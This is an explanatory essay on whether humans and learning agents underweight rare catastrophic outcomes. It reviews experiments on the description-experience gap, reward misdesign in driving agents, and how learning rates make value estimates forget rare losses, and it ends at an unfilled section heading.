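# Do agents trained from sampled experience underweight rare catastrophic outcomes?

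## What it means to underweight a rare outcome

To underweight an outcome is to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists found this pattern in people who learned about gambles by trying them, and it is most harmful when the rare outcome is a disaster. Many artificial agents also learn from sampled results of their actions. These samples contain few disasters, and often none, so AI safety researchers have reason to ask whether the agents underweight rare disasters too.

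The cutoff for calling an outcome "rare" is a convention. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) set the cutoff at a probability of 0.20 or less and called it somewhat arbitrary. Safety work concerns far lower probabilities. A rare outcome is catastrophic when its loss is large enough to determine which option is better on average.

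### Expected value and decision weight

Suppose a gamble pays 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise costs 10 points. The alternative is a sure 0. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products gives the gamble's expected value:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

The gamble gains points on nine plays in ten but loses 0.1 points per play on average, so a chooser who wants the higher average should take the sure 0.

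The two options would be worth the same if the probability of the loss were 1/11, about 0.091, and the gamble would be better at any lower probability. A chooser who underweights the loss only slightly, treating a 10% chance as 9%, will therefore pick the wrong option.

An outcome's influence on choices is called its decision weight. Hertwig and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, a 1979 account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and they stress that researchers infer the weight from what people choose, not from what they say they believe. Call the weight on the loss w and, for simplicity, let the gain carry the remaining 1 − w. Someone who keeps taking the gamble behaves as if (1 − w) − 10w were above zero, so w must be below 1/11. If the same person refuses once the loss grows to 19 points, w must be above 1/20. The observer can then conclude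 that a 10% chance carries a weight between 5% and about 9%, but can't tell why from these choices.

### Learning from description and from experience

The last few paragraphs gave the gamble's outcomes and their probabilities. A person could instead press a button repeatedly and watch the points come up. Psychologists call these two ways of learning about a gamble description and experience. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate them with a childhood vaccine. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine, while their doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one. The parents and the doctor might well disagree about the vaccine, though neither has the facts wrong. In experiments, people choosing from experience tend to give rare outcomes less influence than people choosing from description, a difference known as the description–experience gap.

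*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two protocols for studying how people choose from experience. In a sampling protocol, people draw outcomes without consequence and then make one choice that counts. In a repeated-choice protocol, every draw counts. Under repeated choice, people with partial feedback see only what their chosen option paid, while people with full feedback also see what the other option would have paid. Olschewski and colleagues note that repeated choice closely resembles the "bandit" problems of machine learning, named after the slot machine, in which a program must find the best of several levers by pulling them.

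Bandit problems are the simplest case of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and is then adjusted to make high reward more likely in future. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many agents also store a value estimate for each action, which is a running figure for the reward likely to follow. The adjustments change the agent's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. These may be table entries in a simple agent or connection strengths in a neural network.

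A language model can adapt to outcomes without changing its parameters. If its prompt contains a record of past choices and their results, that record can change its next choice. This is in-context learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts resource-intensive updates to a network's parameters with a single pass through the network that takes the history as input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy as π(a | o, C), the probability of action a given the current observation o and the context C, with the parameters fixed. They count a model's response to a prompt as in-context reinforcement learning only if the context contains evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions.

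A reinforcement learner stores the evidence of a rare loss in its parameters, where later training can overwrite it, whereas a language model holds it in text of limited length. Run and Ding describe a step that produces the context by selecting or compressing the history to fit a budget, so a summary of a thousand uneventful results and one disaster may well leave out the disaster.

### Three faults behind one choice

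Imagine three agents that all prefer the gamble to the sure 0.

One agent has drawn from the gamble ten times and has never seen the loss, so in its experience the gamble has always paid 1 point. The chance of ten gains in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Rarer outcomes are even easier to miss. An agent that tries an action a thousand times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs once in ten thousand tries.

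Another agent has experienced the loss but misestimates its probability or size. If it uses only the last twenty draws, and one of them was a loss, it estimates the probability at 0.05 and the gamble's expected value at +0.45. If it has the right probability but the training software records every loss as −1, it estimates the expected value at +0.8.

The remaining agent correctly estimates a 10% chance of losing 10 points, and it takes the gamble anyway. People do something similar. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports an experiment in which participants overestimated the chance of a rare loss and still mostly chose the option that carried it.

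Language models show a similar split between what they state and what they do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had a model calculate a score for each lever in a bandit problem, combining the average payoff with a bonus for uncertainty. The model identified the right lever in 89% of its written rationales but did not reliably pull it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a grid world, a simple maze of squares, in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. Neither experiment tested rare losses. They show only that a language model can make a correct statement and still act wrongly, so a model that describes a rare loss correctly might still neglect it when choosing.

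The choices alone cannot separate these agents, and each calls for a different remedy. The easiest check is to look in the log for whether the loss ever appeared and how often. If it never did, the experimenter can add it at its true frequency and see whether the agent changes its choice. If it did, the next step is to obtain the agent's estimate of the loss's probability and compare it with both the loss's frequency in the sample and its true probability. An estimate of 0.05 is wrong about the gamble but matches a sample with one loss in twenty. This is sampling error, the gap between an outcome's frequency in a sample and its true probability, and a better memory would not help. The weighting is at fault only if the agent still gambles when its estimate matches the true probability.

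Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in people's choices in a single design. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap by themselves in the raw choices. In the fitted model, which controlled for the samples, people generally *over*weighted rare events, even those learned from experience.

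*STOCKTAKE* (2026) takes the same approach to language-model agents, which must restock an inventory over 26 weeks while hidden conditions change. It compares them with a reference policy that has to infer the conditions from the same noisy symptoms. The usual comparison, with an ideal player who can see the hidden conditions, does not distinguish an agent that could not have known better from one that knew and failed to act.

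An artificial agent's estimate of a loss's probability is hard to isolate. An agent that stores one value per action has no separate probability, because that value already combines how often the loss occurred, how large it was and how heavily each past outcome counted. If the agent always takes the action with the higher value, any underweighting of the loss must already be in the stored values, since none can occur at the moment of choice.

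A language model may not base its choice on the probability it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing payoffs. It takes the model's estimate, either from its words or from its internal activity, and calculates how much more the model would have earned by responding optimally to that estimate. A shortfall means that the model had useful information it didn't use, however it reached its choice. Preferences are even harder to identify. When *The belief-action gap in language model agents* fitted a set of preferences to a model's moves, those preferences predicted only 45.2% of its moves in unfamiliar positions, even after accounting for the model's reasoning. When the fit is this poor, it is hard to tell whether a model has an unusual preference or is failing to act on a normal one.

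### Accepted risks and penalties set too low

An agent can learn the odds correctly, weight them correctly, and still take a gamble with a rare loss. If the loss in the example has a true probability of 0.05, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45, and an agent that maximizes expected points should play. It will lose 10 points now and then, and an observer who sees only the losses may call it reckless. People also take risks they consider worthwhile. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 38%, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%, and in which smokers regarded the pleasure as worth the risk. To test whether an agent underweights the loss, an experimenter can raise the loss's probability step by step. An agent that underweights it will keep playing past about 1/11, the point where an agent that weights it correctly stops.

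The other case that doesn't count as underweighting is an agent whose designer entered the wrong reward. If the designer thinks of the loss as 10 points but enters it as 5, the gamble is worth +0.4 in reward, and perfect training will produce an agent that takes it. The error is in the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to events, so an engineer can find it without running any agent.

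Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for nine published reward functions. They first compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher score. Probability plays no part in that comparison, because the crash is certain. They then calculated each function's indifference point, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

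score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Converted into kilometres per collision, none of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which real-world standards do not fit.)

One argument for a low crash penalty is that a learner penalized heavily for every early crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves, so that the finished policy reflects how bad a crash actually is.

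### Why expected value is the benchmark

To underweight an outcome is to give it less weight than it should have, and the usual standard is its probability, which is the weight it has in an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives two kinds of argument for this standard. The first is that over many independent plays of the same gamble, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. The second rests on theorems showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some measure of worth, called utility. A simpler reason applies in reinforcement learning, where engineers usually train agents to maximise expected total reward, so judging an agent by expected value means judging it by the goal of its own training.

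Someone worried about irreversible harm can object to judging a choice by its average result over many repetitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many decisions do not repeat, and that even when they do, one result can change the odds of the next. An agent that wipes out a company's only records does not get to repeat that choice a thousand times and receive the average result.

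One response is to keep maximizing expected value but count the loss as larger because it can never be undone. Another is to change the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* describes risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets a chooser give extra weight to worse outcomes. With two outcomes, the calculation starts from the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting it. A cautious chooser might use r(p) = p². A gamble with a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 10 then scores −10 + 0.95² × 11, or about −0.07, so the chooser declines it even though its expected value is +0.45. Someone who considered only the worst possible outcome would decline the gamble however small the chance of loss.

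Critics cited in the entry argue that agents who follow cautious rules like Buchak's can turn down free information, or make plans that they later refuse to carry out. The dispute is unsettled, but it affects only some gambles. Under such a rule, a gamble is never worth more than its expected value, so taking the original bet, at −0.1 a play, is a bad choice by both the rule and expected value. The two standards can disagree about bets like the one at 5%, which can be acceptable by expected value but too risky for those who would bear the loss.

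## People learning about gambles by trying them

The evidence that people underweight rare outcomes when they learn from experience comes mostly from simple gambles played for small amounts of money. Hertwig and colleagues tested 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, using six problems that each offered a choice between two options. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each press drew one outcome at no cost. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of the six problems, so the percentages for any one problem compare 25 people with 25 others.

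The table shows how many people chose the option with the rare outcome. When an option's stated chance is below 100%, the other outcome is 0.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (bad) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | −32 (bad) | 36% | 72% |
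| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | 0 (good) | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (good) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (good) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (good) | 64% | 12% |

If people underweight rare outcomes when they learn by sampling, they should choose an option with a rare bad outcome more often than people who read a description of it, and an option with a rare good outcome less often. Choices differed in this direction in all six problems, by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3.

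Only the second row involves a rare loss, and there sampling doubled the share of students who took the risk, from 36% to 72%. The mistake cost them only 0.4 cents on average, because the gamble loses an average of 3.2 points and the alternative loses 3. Slight underweighting is enough to cause this mistake. Someone who values points at face value will take the gamble if they give the loss a weight below 3/32, or about 9.4%, instead of its true 10%.

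The students who sampled drew a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. On average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. In the rare-loss problem, 12 students saw the loss less often than expected, which in such short samples usually meant never, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six took the gamble despite having plenty of evidence of the danger, but 13 people are too few to settle why.

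Greg Barron and Ido Erev, two of Hertwig's coauthors, had already used the same six problems in an experiment published in 2003, in which participants made repeated choices instead of sampling freely. Every press counted, and participants saw its payoff. Offered an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3, they chose the gamble in 63% of trials. Only 20% of people chose it when Kahneman and Tversky described the same options to them in 1979. That comparison spans two studies, but Hertwig and colleagues found a similar reversal within one. Their sampling group's choice rates also had a correlation of 0.93 with Barron and Erev's across the six problems, so they concluded that the underweighting comes from direct experience and does not require repeated choice.

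### How large the gap is

Later experiments found a smaller gap on average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, from experiments in which people either sampled gambles or read matching descriptions of them. People chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome 9.7 percentage points more often after sampling than after reading. The difference was in this direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison.

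The average combines types of problem with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure outcome, but nearly zero when both options were gambles. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because it uses only the rarer of two unlikely outcomes. However, a second measure, based on the predictions of prospect theory, still showed a smaller gap for pairs of gambles. The near-zero figure also depends heavily on two large studies, which supplied more than half of the choices between gambles.

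The problems with the 20-point gap resemble a choice between a reliable option and a shortcut that occasionally ends in disaster. The gap in those problems also widened as the rare outcome became less likely. But many real decisions offer no sure option, and for these the human evidence gives much less reason to expect a strong effect.

Wulff and colleagues also confirmed that people stop sampling early. People drew a median of 20 times across both options, and in 36% of cases they chose without having seen every possible outcome. They made one or two extra draws when losses were involved.

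### What remains when people have seen a fair sample

Researchers agree that small samples often miss rare outcomes, but they disagree about whether people also give too little weight to the rare outcomes they do see. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error was the main source of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on description. In a later experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap in the raw choices, which also suggests that sampling error is the main source.

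Researchers have tried several ways of removing the sampling error. Some required people to draw a large sample, or arranged the draws to match the true probabilities exactly. Two experiments with matched draws still found gaps of 18.7 and 22.7 points. Other researchers gave one person a written description of what another had sampled, so that both had the same information. The gap then shrank to 4.8 points in one experiment and 10 in another. Averaging over all the methods, Wulff and colleagues put the remaining gap at 14.8 points. Their overall figure is smaller, at 9.7 points, but the two averages come from different sets of studies and problems, so the difference does not mean that removing sampling error widened the gap.

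Each method has drawbacks. If the first person never drew the 32 in the table's fifth problem, the second person reads a choice between a sure 0 and a sure 3. Both will take the 3, and their agreement doesn't show how either would weight a rare outcome. Wulff and colleagues therefore also searched their pooled data for cases in which the frequency people saw was within a tenth of the true probability. Six problems had enough such cases to analyze, and five of them still had a gap in the usual direction.

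Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, came to a different conclusion. They objected that a preference for a gamble can reflect how people value money as well as how they weight probabilities, so they first measured how each of 89 students valued money. They then offered each student a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, calculated so that a student who weighted the probability correctly would have no preference. Some students read the contents of two virtual urns with 20 balls each. Others drew every ball, one at a time without replacement, and so saw the exact probabilities.

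Students who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than those who read about them. Their choices did not significantly overweight or underweight outcomes with a probability of 5% or 10%, and clearly underweighted only those with a probability of 20%. All the prizes were gains, so the experiment did not test how people respond to rare losses.

Aydogan and Gao also explain how averaging over people with different samples can produce a gap. Suppose that everyone treats a 10% chance as if it were 19%, and a 20% chance as if it were 26%. Each person draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome. Half never see the outcome, and half see it once, so it looks to them like a 20% chance. Those who never saw it give it no weight and the others give it 26%, for an average of 13%. That is below the 19% that the same people would give to a described 10% chance, even though they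 weight probabilities the same way in both cases.

Attempts to measure directly how people weight rare outcomes learned from experience have produced conflicting results. Among the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported underweighting and 14 reported overweighting. The experiments differed in whether people chose their own sample size, whether they received a list of the possible outcomes and how the researchers estimated the weights.

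People can underweight rare events even when they can see the probabilities, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. In *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*, Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025) had pairs of people play a game for 60 rounds with a full description always on the screen. In each round, the first player could stay out and receive 0 points, or enter. If the first player entered, they lost 5 points unless the second player cooperated, in which case they faced a lottery with a 0.9 probability of gaining 5 points and a 0.1 probability of losing 100. The lottery loses 5.5 points on average, so entering lost points on average whatever the second player did. Most pairs still settled on entering and cooperating.

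A first player might enter out of boredom, or to spare the partner the loss that staying out imposed. Plonsky and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the lottery's rare outcome was a gain of 100. Boredom and kindness should have had the same effect there, but first players entered much less. Plonsky and colleagues model the choices as a combination of kindness, strategy and a tendency to rely on a few past rounds. If this model is right, people can know the odds of a disaster and still choose largely based on what has happened to them recently.

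Sampling error is therefore the best-supported cause of the gap, and the largest cause in free sampling. Something else contributes in at least some settings, especially when people choose repeatedly and see the results. Recency may be part of it, since later draws predict choices better than earlier ones. However, Wulff and colleagues found this only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling.

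### Overestimating a loss and still risking it

Barron and Yechiam asked participants to choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Participants mostly chose the gamble, even though they estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25% on average, which would make the gamble's average loss 5 points.

*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this result in three experiments and offered an explanation. Participants made 120 choices with full feedback, and from the 41st round they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come up next. The rounds were independent, but most participants seemed to look for a pattern. Just after a loss they thought another was unlikely, and over the following rounds they increasingly expected one. Only 23% gave estimates that fitted a constant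 probability better than a changing one.

On this account, people try to predict each round. They take the gamble when they expect it to be harmless and the sure loss when they think the large loss is due. Since the gamble is harmless in 85% of rounds, they take it most of the time. 83% of participants took the gamble less often when they gave a higher chance of the large loss, so their choices were roughly consistent with their beliefs. Their mistake was to believe that they could predict the next round. This made their estimates vary widely, and because an estimate near 15% can rise much further than it can fall, the variation raised the average.

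People remembered the losses fairly well. Every participant in the second and third experiments saw 18 losses, and at the end they recalled about 15 on average. A person's forecast of the next round and their count of past losses suggested different things about what they had learned, so an experimenter who wants to separate belief from weighting has to decide which belief to ask for.

When Szollosi and colleagues paid participants for accurate estimates as well as for their choices, the estimates moved closer to 15%. Participants did not become more cautious, and in the largest experiment they took the gamble more often. This was not a mistake, in the sense that the gamble and the sure outcome had the same expected value. But it shows that correcting an overestimate of how likely a rare bad outcome is can increase risk-taking.

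### When the rare outcome is extreme

People might be less likely to neglect a rare disaster because disasters are memorable. In experiments with even odds, people choose as if the best and worst outcomes on offer were more likely than they are, apparently because they remember extremes more readily. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023), Mason, Ludvig and colleagues tested what happens when an outcome is both rare and extreme.

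In the experiment, 250 students chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and saw the outcomes of both doors. For one group, a risky door took away 40 points 10% of the time and otherwise nothing, while the safe door always took away 4. The loss of 40 was the worst outcome in the experiment. For the other group, a risky door gave 40 points 90% of the time and otherwise nothing, while the safe door always gave 36. The rare outcome for this group was a disappointing 0, which was not extreme because the group also faced losses of up to 40 on other doors.

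In the second half of the experiment, people took the risky door 91.3% of the time when the rare bad outcome was 0, and 79.1% of the time when it was the extreme loss, the worst in the experiment, which they had every opportunity to see and probably remembered well. This comparison is between a gain and a loss, so extremity may not explain all of the difference. But there was a similar shift for good outcomes. People took the risky door 24.4% of the time when the rare prize was extreme, and 6.7% of the time when it was not. Mason and colleagues concluded that the effects of rarity and extremity add together, and that the effect of rarity is much larger.

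Rats seem to behave differently. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, a study in eLife, let 20 rats choose among four ports that delivered sugar pellets or forced them to wait. Two of the ports could impose a wait of 240 seconds, with a probability below 1%. The other two never imposed more than 15 seconds, but their usual waits were 6 or 12 seconds instead of 3 or 9. A rat that ignored the rare event should have preferred the ports with the possible 240-second wait. Thirteen of the 20 mostly chose the safer ports, and about half of those did so on more than 90% of choices. Their preference for ports that could deliver a rare reward of 80 pellets was weaker.

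The experimenters had assigned the two safe ports to the positions each rat already preferred before the gambles began. A reviewer, whose report eLife published with the study, pointed out that the rats may have just kept going to their preferred positions. The experimenters replied that the rats spread their choices over several ports, but a rat that divides its time between its two favorite positions would do that too. The reviewer also noted that the dangerous ports differed in other ways, including a 5% chance of a 36-second wait, which might have been enough to deter the rats. eLife judged *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* important but found its evidence for a specific sensitivity to extreme events incomplete.

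People have since behaved similarly on the same task. A 2026 conference abstract, *Coping with Rare and Extreme Events*, reports that participants strongly avoided extreme losses with a probability under 2%, and avoided risky options after experiencing one. One version of the task gave them a partial description of the outcomes. The abstract gives no choice rates, so its results are hard to compare with those of the experiments in which people accepted rare losses.

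If the avoidance is real, it shows that a sufficiently bad outcome can dominate later choices even when it is very rare, so underweighting is not an inevitable result of learning from experience. But the rats had all experienced the long wait at least four times during training, and they could go elsewhere. The reviewer observed that people facing a possible disaster have usually never experienced it and have only heard that it could happen. The choices of Hertwig and colleagues' students also differed with their experience. All those who had rarely or never encountered the large loss took the gamble, and about half of the others refused it.

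A single bad result can also create lasting avoidance. Under partial feedback, a learner that then avoids the option gets no further evidence about it, so it never corrects an estimate that may be too low. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. It can make a learner look properly careful about a rare disaster, or even too careful, when it has only stopped trying the option. Because the learner must first experience a bad result and survive it, this kind of caution can't protect anything that the first disaster destroys.

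### Small losses and moderate odds

None of these experiments put anything important at risk, let alone enough to ruin someone. The largest loss in Hertwig and colleagues' problems was worth 64 cents, and the 20-point loss in Szollosi and colleagues' first experiment was worth 10 Australian cents. Higher stakes do change how people search. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, multiplying the payoffs by ten raised the typical sample from 11 draws to 33, but a gap of 13 points remained.

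The options were also close in value, and in the studies by Mason and colleagues and Szollosi and colleagues, the gamble and the sure outcome were exactly equal on average. Such designs are good for detecting a slight preference either way, but they don't show how much worse the gamble could get before people refused it. Plonsky and colleagues' lottery is more informative because it would break even only if the 100-point loss had a probability of about 4.8%, less than half the true probability, though concern for the partner may have made entering more attractive.

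In the human experiments, "rare" mostly means a probability between 2.5% and 20%. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grows as outcomes become rarer, but their data cannot show whether it keeps growing at one in ten thousand. At those odds a learner may well never see the outcome, so the number of draws matters more than exactly how the learner weights outcomes.

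## A simple learning algorithm and a rare large loss

A program that stores a single value estimate for each option can show much of the same behaviour as the people in these experiments. It is easier to study than a person because an experimenter can calculate exactly what it will do. A rare loss can have too little influence on the estimate if the program never encountered it or if later gains have outweighed it, and too much influence if the program stops trying the option afterwards.

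### How many trials it takes to see a rare loss

If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 0.05 after about 3/p trials, so a learner needs about that many to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. That means about 30 trials for an event with a probability of 10%, and about 30,000 for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A loss ten times larger with the same probability takes just as many trials to discover.

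Suppose a gamble usually gains 1 point but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000. Its expected value is about −9 points per play. Many learners each play it 1,000 times, and each estimates the gamble's value by averaging the outcomes of its own plays.

| Losses seen in 1,000 plays | Share of learners | Estimated value per play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | +1 |
| One | 9.0% | −99 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | −199 or lower |

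The average of all these estimates is −9, which is correct. But no learner's own estimate is close to −9, and nine in ten would prefer the gamble to a sure 0. An experimenter who looked only at the average estimate would not notice that most learners would choose badly. Sampling error alone causes this, because each learner gives equal weight to every outcome it sampled and most never sampled the loss.

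Even when a sample is large enough to contain the rare event, it is more likely to contain too few cases of it than too many. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the event has a 10% chance, so the expected count is two. On average, 285 of them see the event exactly twice, 392 see it fewer times, and 323 see it more times.

Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives a test for when a sample is small in this sense. Most samples of size k will miss an event of probability p if (1 − p)^k is greater than one half. This is true of samples of up to 13 for an event with a probability of 5%, and up to 6,931 for one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so several thousand observations can still be a small sample.

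A run of trials without a loss is weak evidence that losses are very rare. After n such trials, a learner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only loss probabilities above about 3/n. The gamble with the 100,000-point loss breaks even when the probability of the loss is about 1 in 100,000, so a learner would need about 300,000 trials without a loss to conclude with the same confidence that the gamble was worth taking.

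Sharing records helps. If 30 learners pool their 1,000 trials each, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has seen the loss. A single loss among those 30,000 outcomes would lower the pooled average to −2.3, so the whole group would refuse the gamble.

### When later gains outweigh a loss

A learner that has seen the loss can still come to favour the gamble again. Many learning algorithms do not keep a plain average of all past outcomes. After each outcome r, they adjust the estimate q by a fixed fraction of the error:

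q ← q + α(r − q)

The fraction α is the learning rate. With α = 0.3, each outcome moves the estimate 30% of the way towards that outcome. It also reduces the influence of every earlier outcome by 30%, so after ten more outcomes a loss has less than 3% of its original influence. With α = 0.01, it still has about 90%. A high learning rate helps when conditions change, because old outcomes may then be misleading, but when conditions stay the same it discounts evidence that is still useful.

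Suppose a learner chooses between a sure 0 and the earlier gamble, which yields +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. The learner gets full feedback.

Suppose α = 0.3 and a long run of gains has brought the estimate almost to 1, its highest possible value. A loss then takes it to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. The next four gains raise it to −1.31, −0.62, −0.13 and +0.21. If the estimate was lower before the loss, recovery takes at least as long. The gamble can therefore look better than the sure 0 only if the last four outcomes were all gains, which has a probability of 0.9^4, or about 66%. A learner that always takes the better-looking option will play this losing gamble in about 63% of rounds, slightly less than 66%, because the estimate needs longer to recover when losses fall close together.

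With α = 0.01, a loss lowers the estimate by only about 0.1, and the estimate stays much closer to the true value. The gamble then looks better about a third of the time, compared with about 9% of the time with α = 0.001.

At all three learning rates, the estimate's long-run average is the correct value, −0.1. With a high rate, however, the estimate is slightly too high most of the time and far too low just after a loss. The learner's choice depends only on whether the estimate is above zero, so the brief, large underestimates do not offset the long periods of slight overestimation.

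How low the learning rate needs to be depends on how rare the loss is. The next table is for the earlier gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 points, again with full feedback. The table's last column is an upper limit, calculated the same way as the 66% above.

| Learning rate | Gains needed after a loss before the gamble looks good again | Largest share of rounds in which it looks good |
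|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | about 690 | 93% |
| 0.001 | about 4,600 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | about 23,000 | 10% |

A rate of 0.01 works fairly well when the loss occurs once in ten rounds. When it occurs once in ten thousand, the same rate lets the learner forget each disaster long before the next one is likely to happen. A rate of 0.0001 mostly solves this problem, but the learner then needs tens of thousands of rounds to form a useful estimate of anything. (Neural networks can also lose old evidence through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on newer data disrupts what they learned before. A learner with a separate number for each option doesn't have that problem.)

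### Do people rely on recent outcomes or on small samples?

The update rule is also one of the main explanations for why people underweight rare outcomes when they choose repeatedly. The rival theory is that people remember many past outcomes but consult only a few, picked more or less at random, for each choice. Both theories predict that people will neglect rare losses. Under the rival theory, someone who consults six random memories of the gamble above has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of finding no loss among them.

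Researchers have tested the two theories on the same data. Ofir Yakobi and colleagues had 246 people choose repeatedly among three keys, with full feedback, for 100 rounds in each condition. In one condition, the safe key always gave 0.6 points. A riskier key gave 1.2 points in 97% of rounds and took away 20 in the other 3%. The riskiest key gave 1.5 points in 94% of rounds and took away 20 in the other 6%. It had the lowest expected value, 0.21 points, yet most participants preferred it to the safe key.

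Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, found that the update rule with a single learning rate of 0.16 reproduced the overall choice rates well, but when they fitted each person separately, almost nobody had a rate close to 0.16. About 64% had a rate of 0.15 or lower. Another 32% had a rate of 0.85 or higher, so their choices depended on little more than the last outcome or two. After an accident, people with high rates were more likely to choose the safe key in the next round, but the effect was gone one round later. On this account, a minority with very short memories caused much of the reckless behaviour.

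Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, three of the original experimenters, disagreed with Spektor and Wulff. In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022), they kept the model but replaced its updated estimate with the average of a few randomly selected past rounds. They fitted both versions to each person's choices in some conditions and used them to predict that person's choices in another. The random-sampling version predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%).

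Erev and colleagues also measured how much more often people chose a key when it had just given the best payoff than when it had not. The typical difference was 16 percentage points. The sampling model predicted a similar figure, while the updating model predicted 41 points. Neither model accounted for people's tendency to repeat their last choice, which they did about 80% of the time. In simulations, ignoring this tendency distorted the updating model's predictions more than the sampling model's.

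The timing of people's reactions is also hard to reconcile with simple recency. If a loss only fades from memory, its influence should be greatest in the next round and then decline. Erev instead describes a wavy recency effect, in which people respond least to a rare, extreme outcome about three rounds after it happens and most 11 to 16 rounds after it. Spektor and Wulff accept that the update rule cannot produce this pattern. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* notes that the effect conflicts with the assumption in popular learning models that a good outcome makes people more likely to choose the same option next.

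One explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. In Erev's example, which uses the same gamble of +1 or −10, a person in round 64 looks for earlier rounds that followed the same three outcomes as the last three. If those outcomes were all gains, there are about 44 such rounds on average, and the probability that the gamble's average payoff in them is positive is 0.495. If one was a loss, there are fewer than five such rounds, and the probability rises to about 0.59. A recent loss therefore makes the person *more* likely to take the gamble, because it leaves few similar cases.

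This is a sensible strategy if outcomes follow a pattern. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) found it more effective than relying on the most recent outcomes across a wide range of changing environments. Random sampling would do badly in some of those environments. Erev and colleagues imagine a key that gives 4 points in every fifth round and takes away 1 point in the others. Most people would surely notice the pattern and choose the key in round 100, but the sampling model predicts that only 29% would.

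Random sampling therefore predicts people's choices better than simple recency does, though neither describes them completely. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can often identify the mechanism from the code. If only the choices are available, their timing helps distinguish the two mechanisms. An agent with a high learning rate avoids the gamble just after a loss and returns to it after a predictable number of gains. An agent that samples its whole history at random is influenced no more by a loss from ten rounds ago than by one from a thousand rounds ago. The remedies also differ, since lowering the learning rate does not help an agent that stores every outcome but samples only six.

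### When a learner stops trying the option

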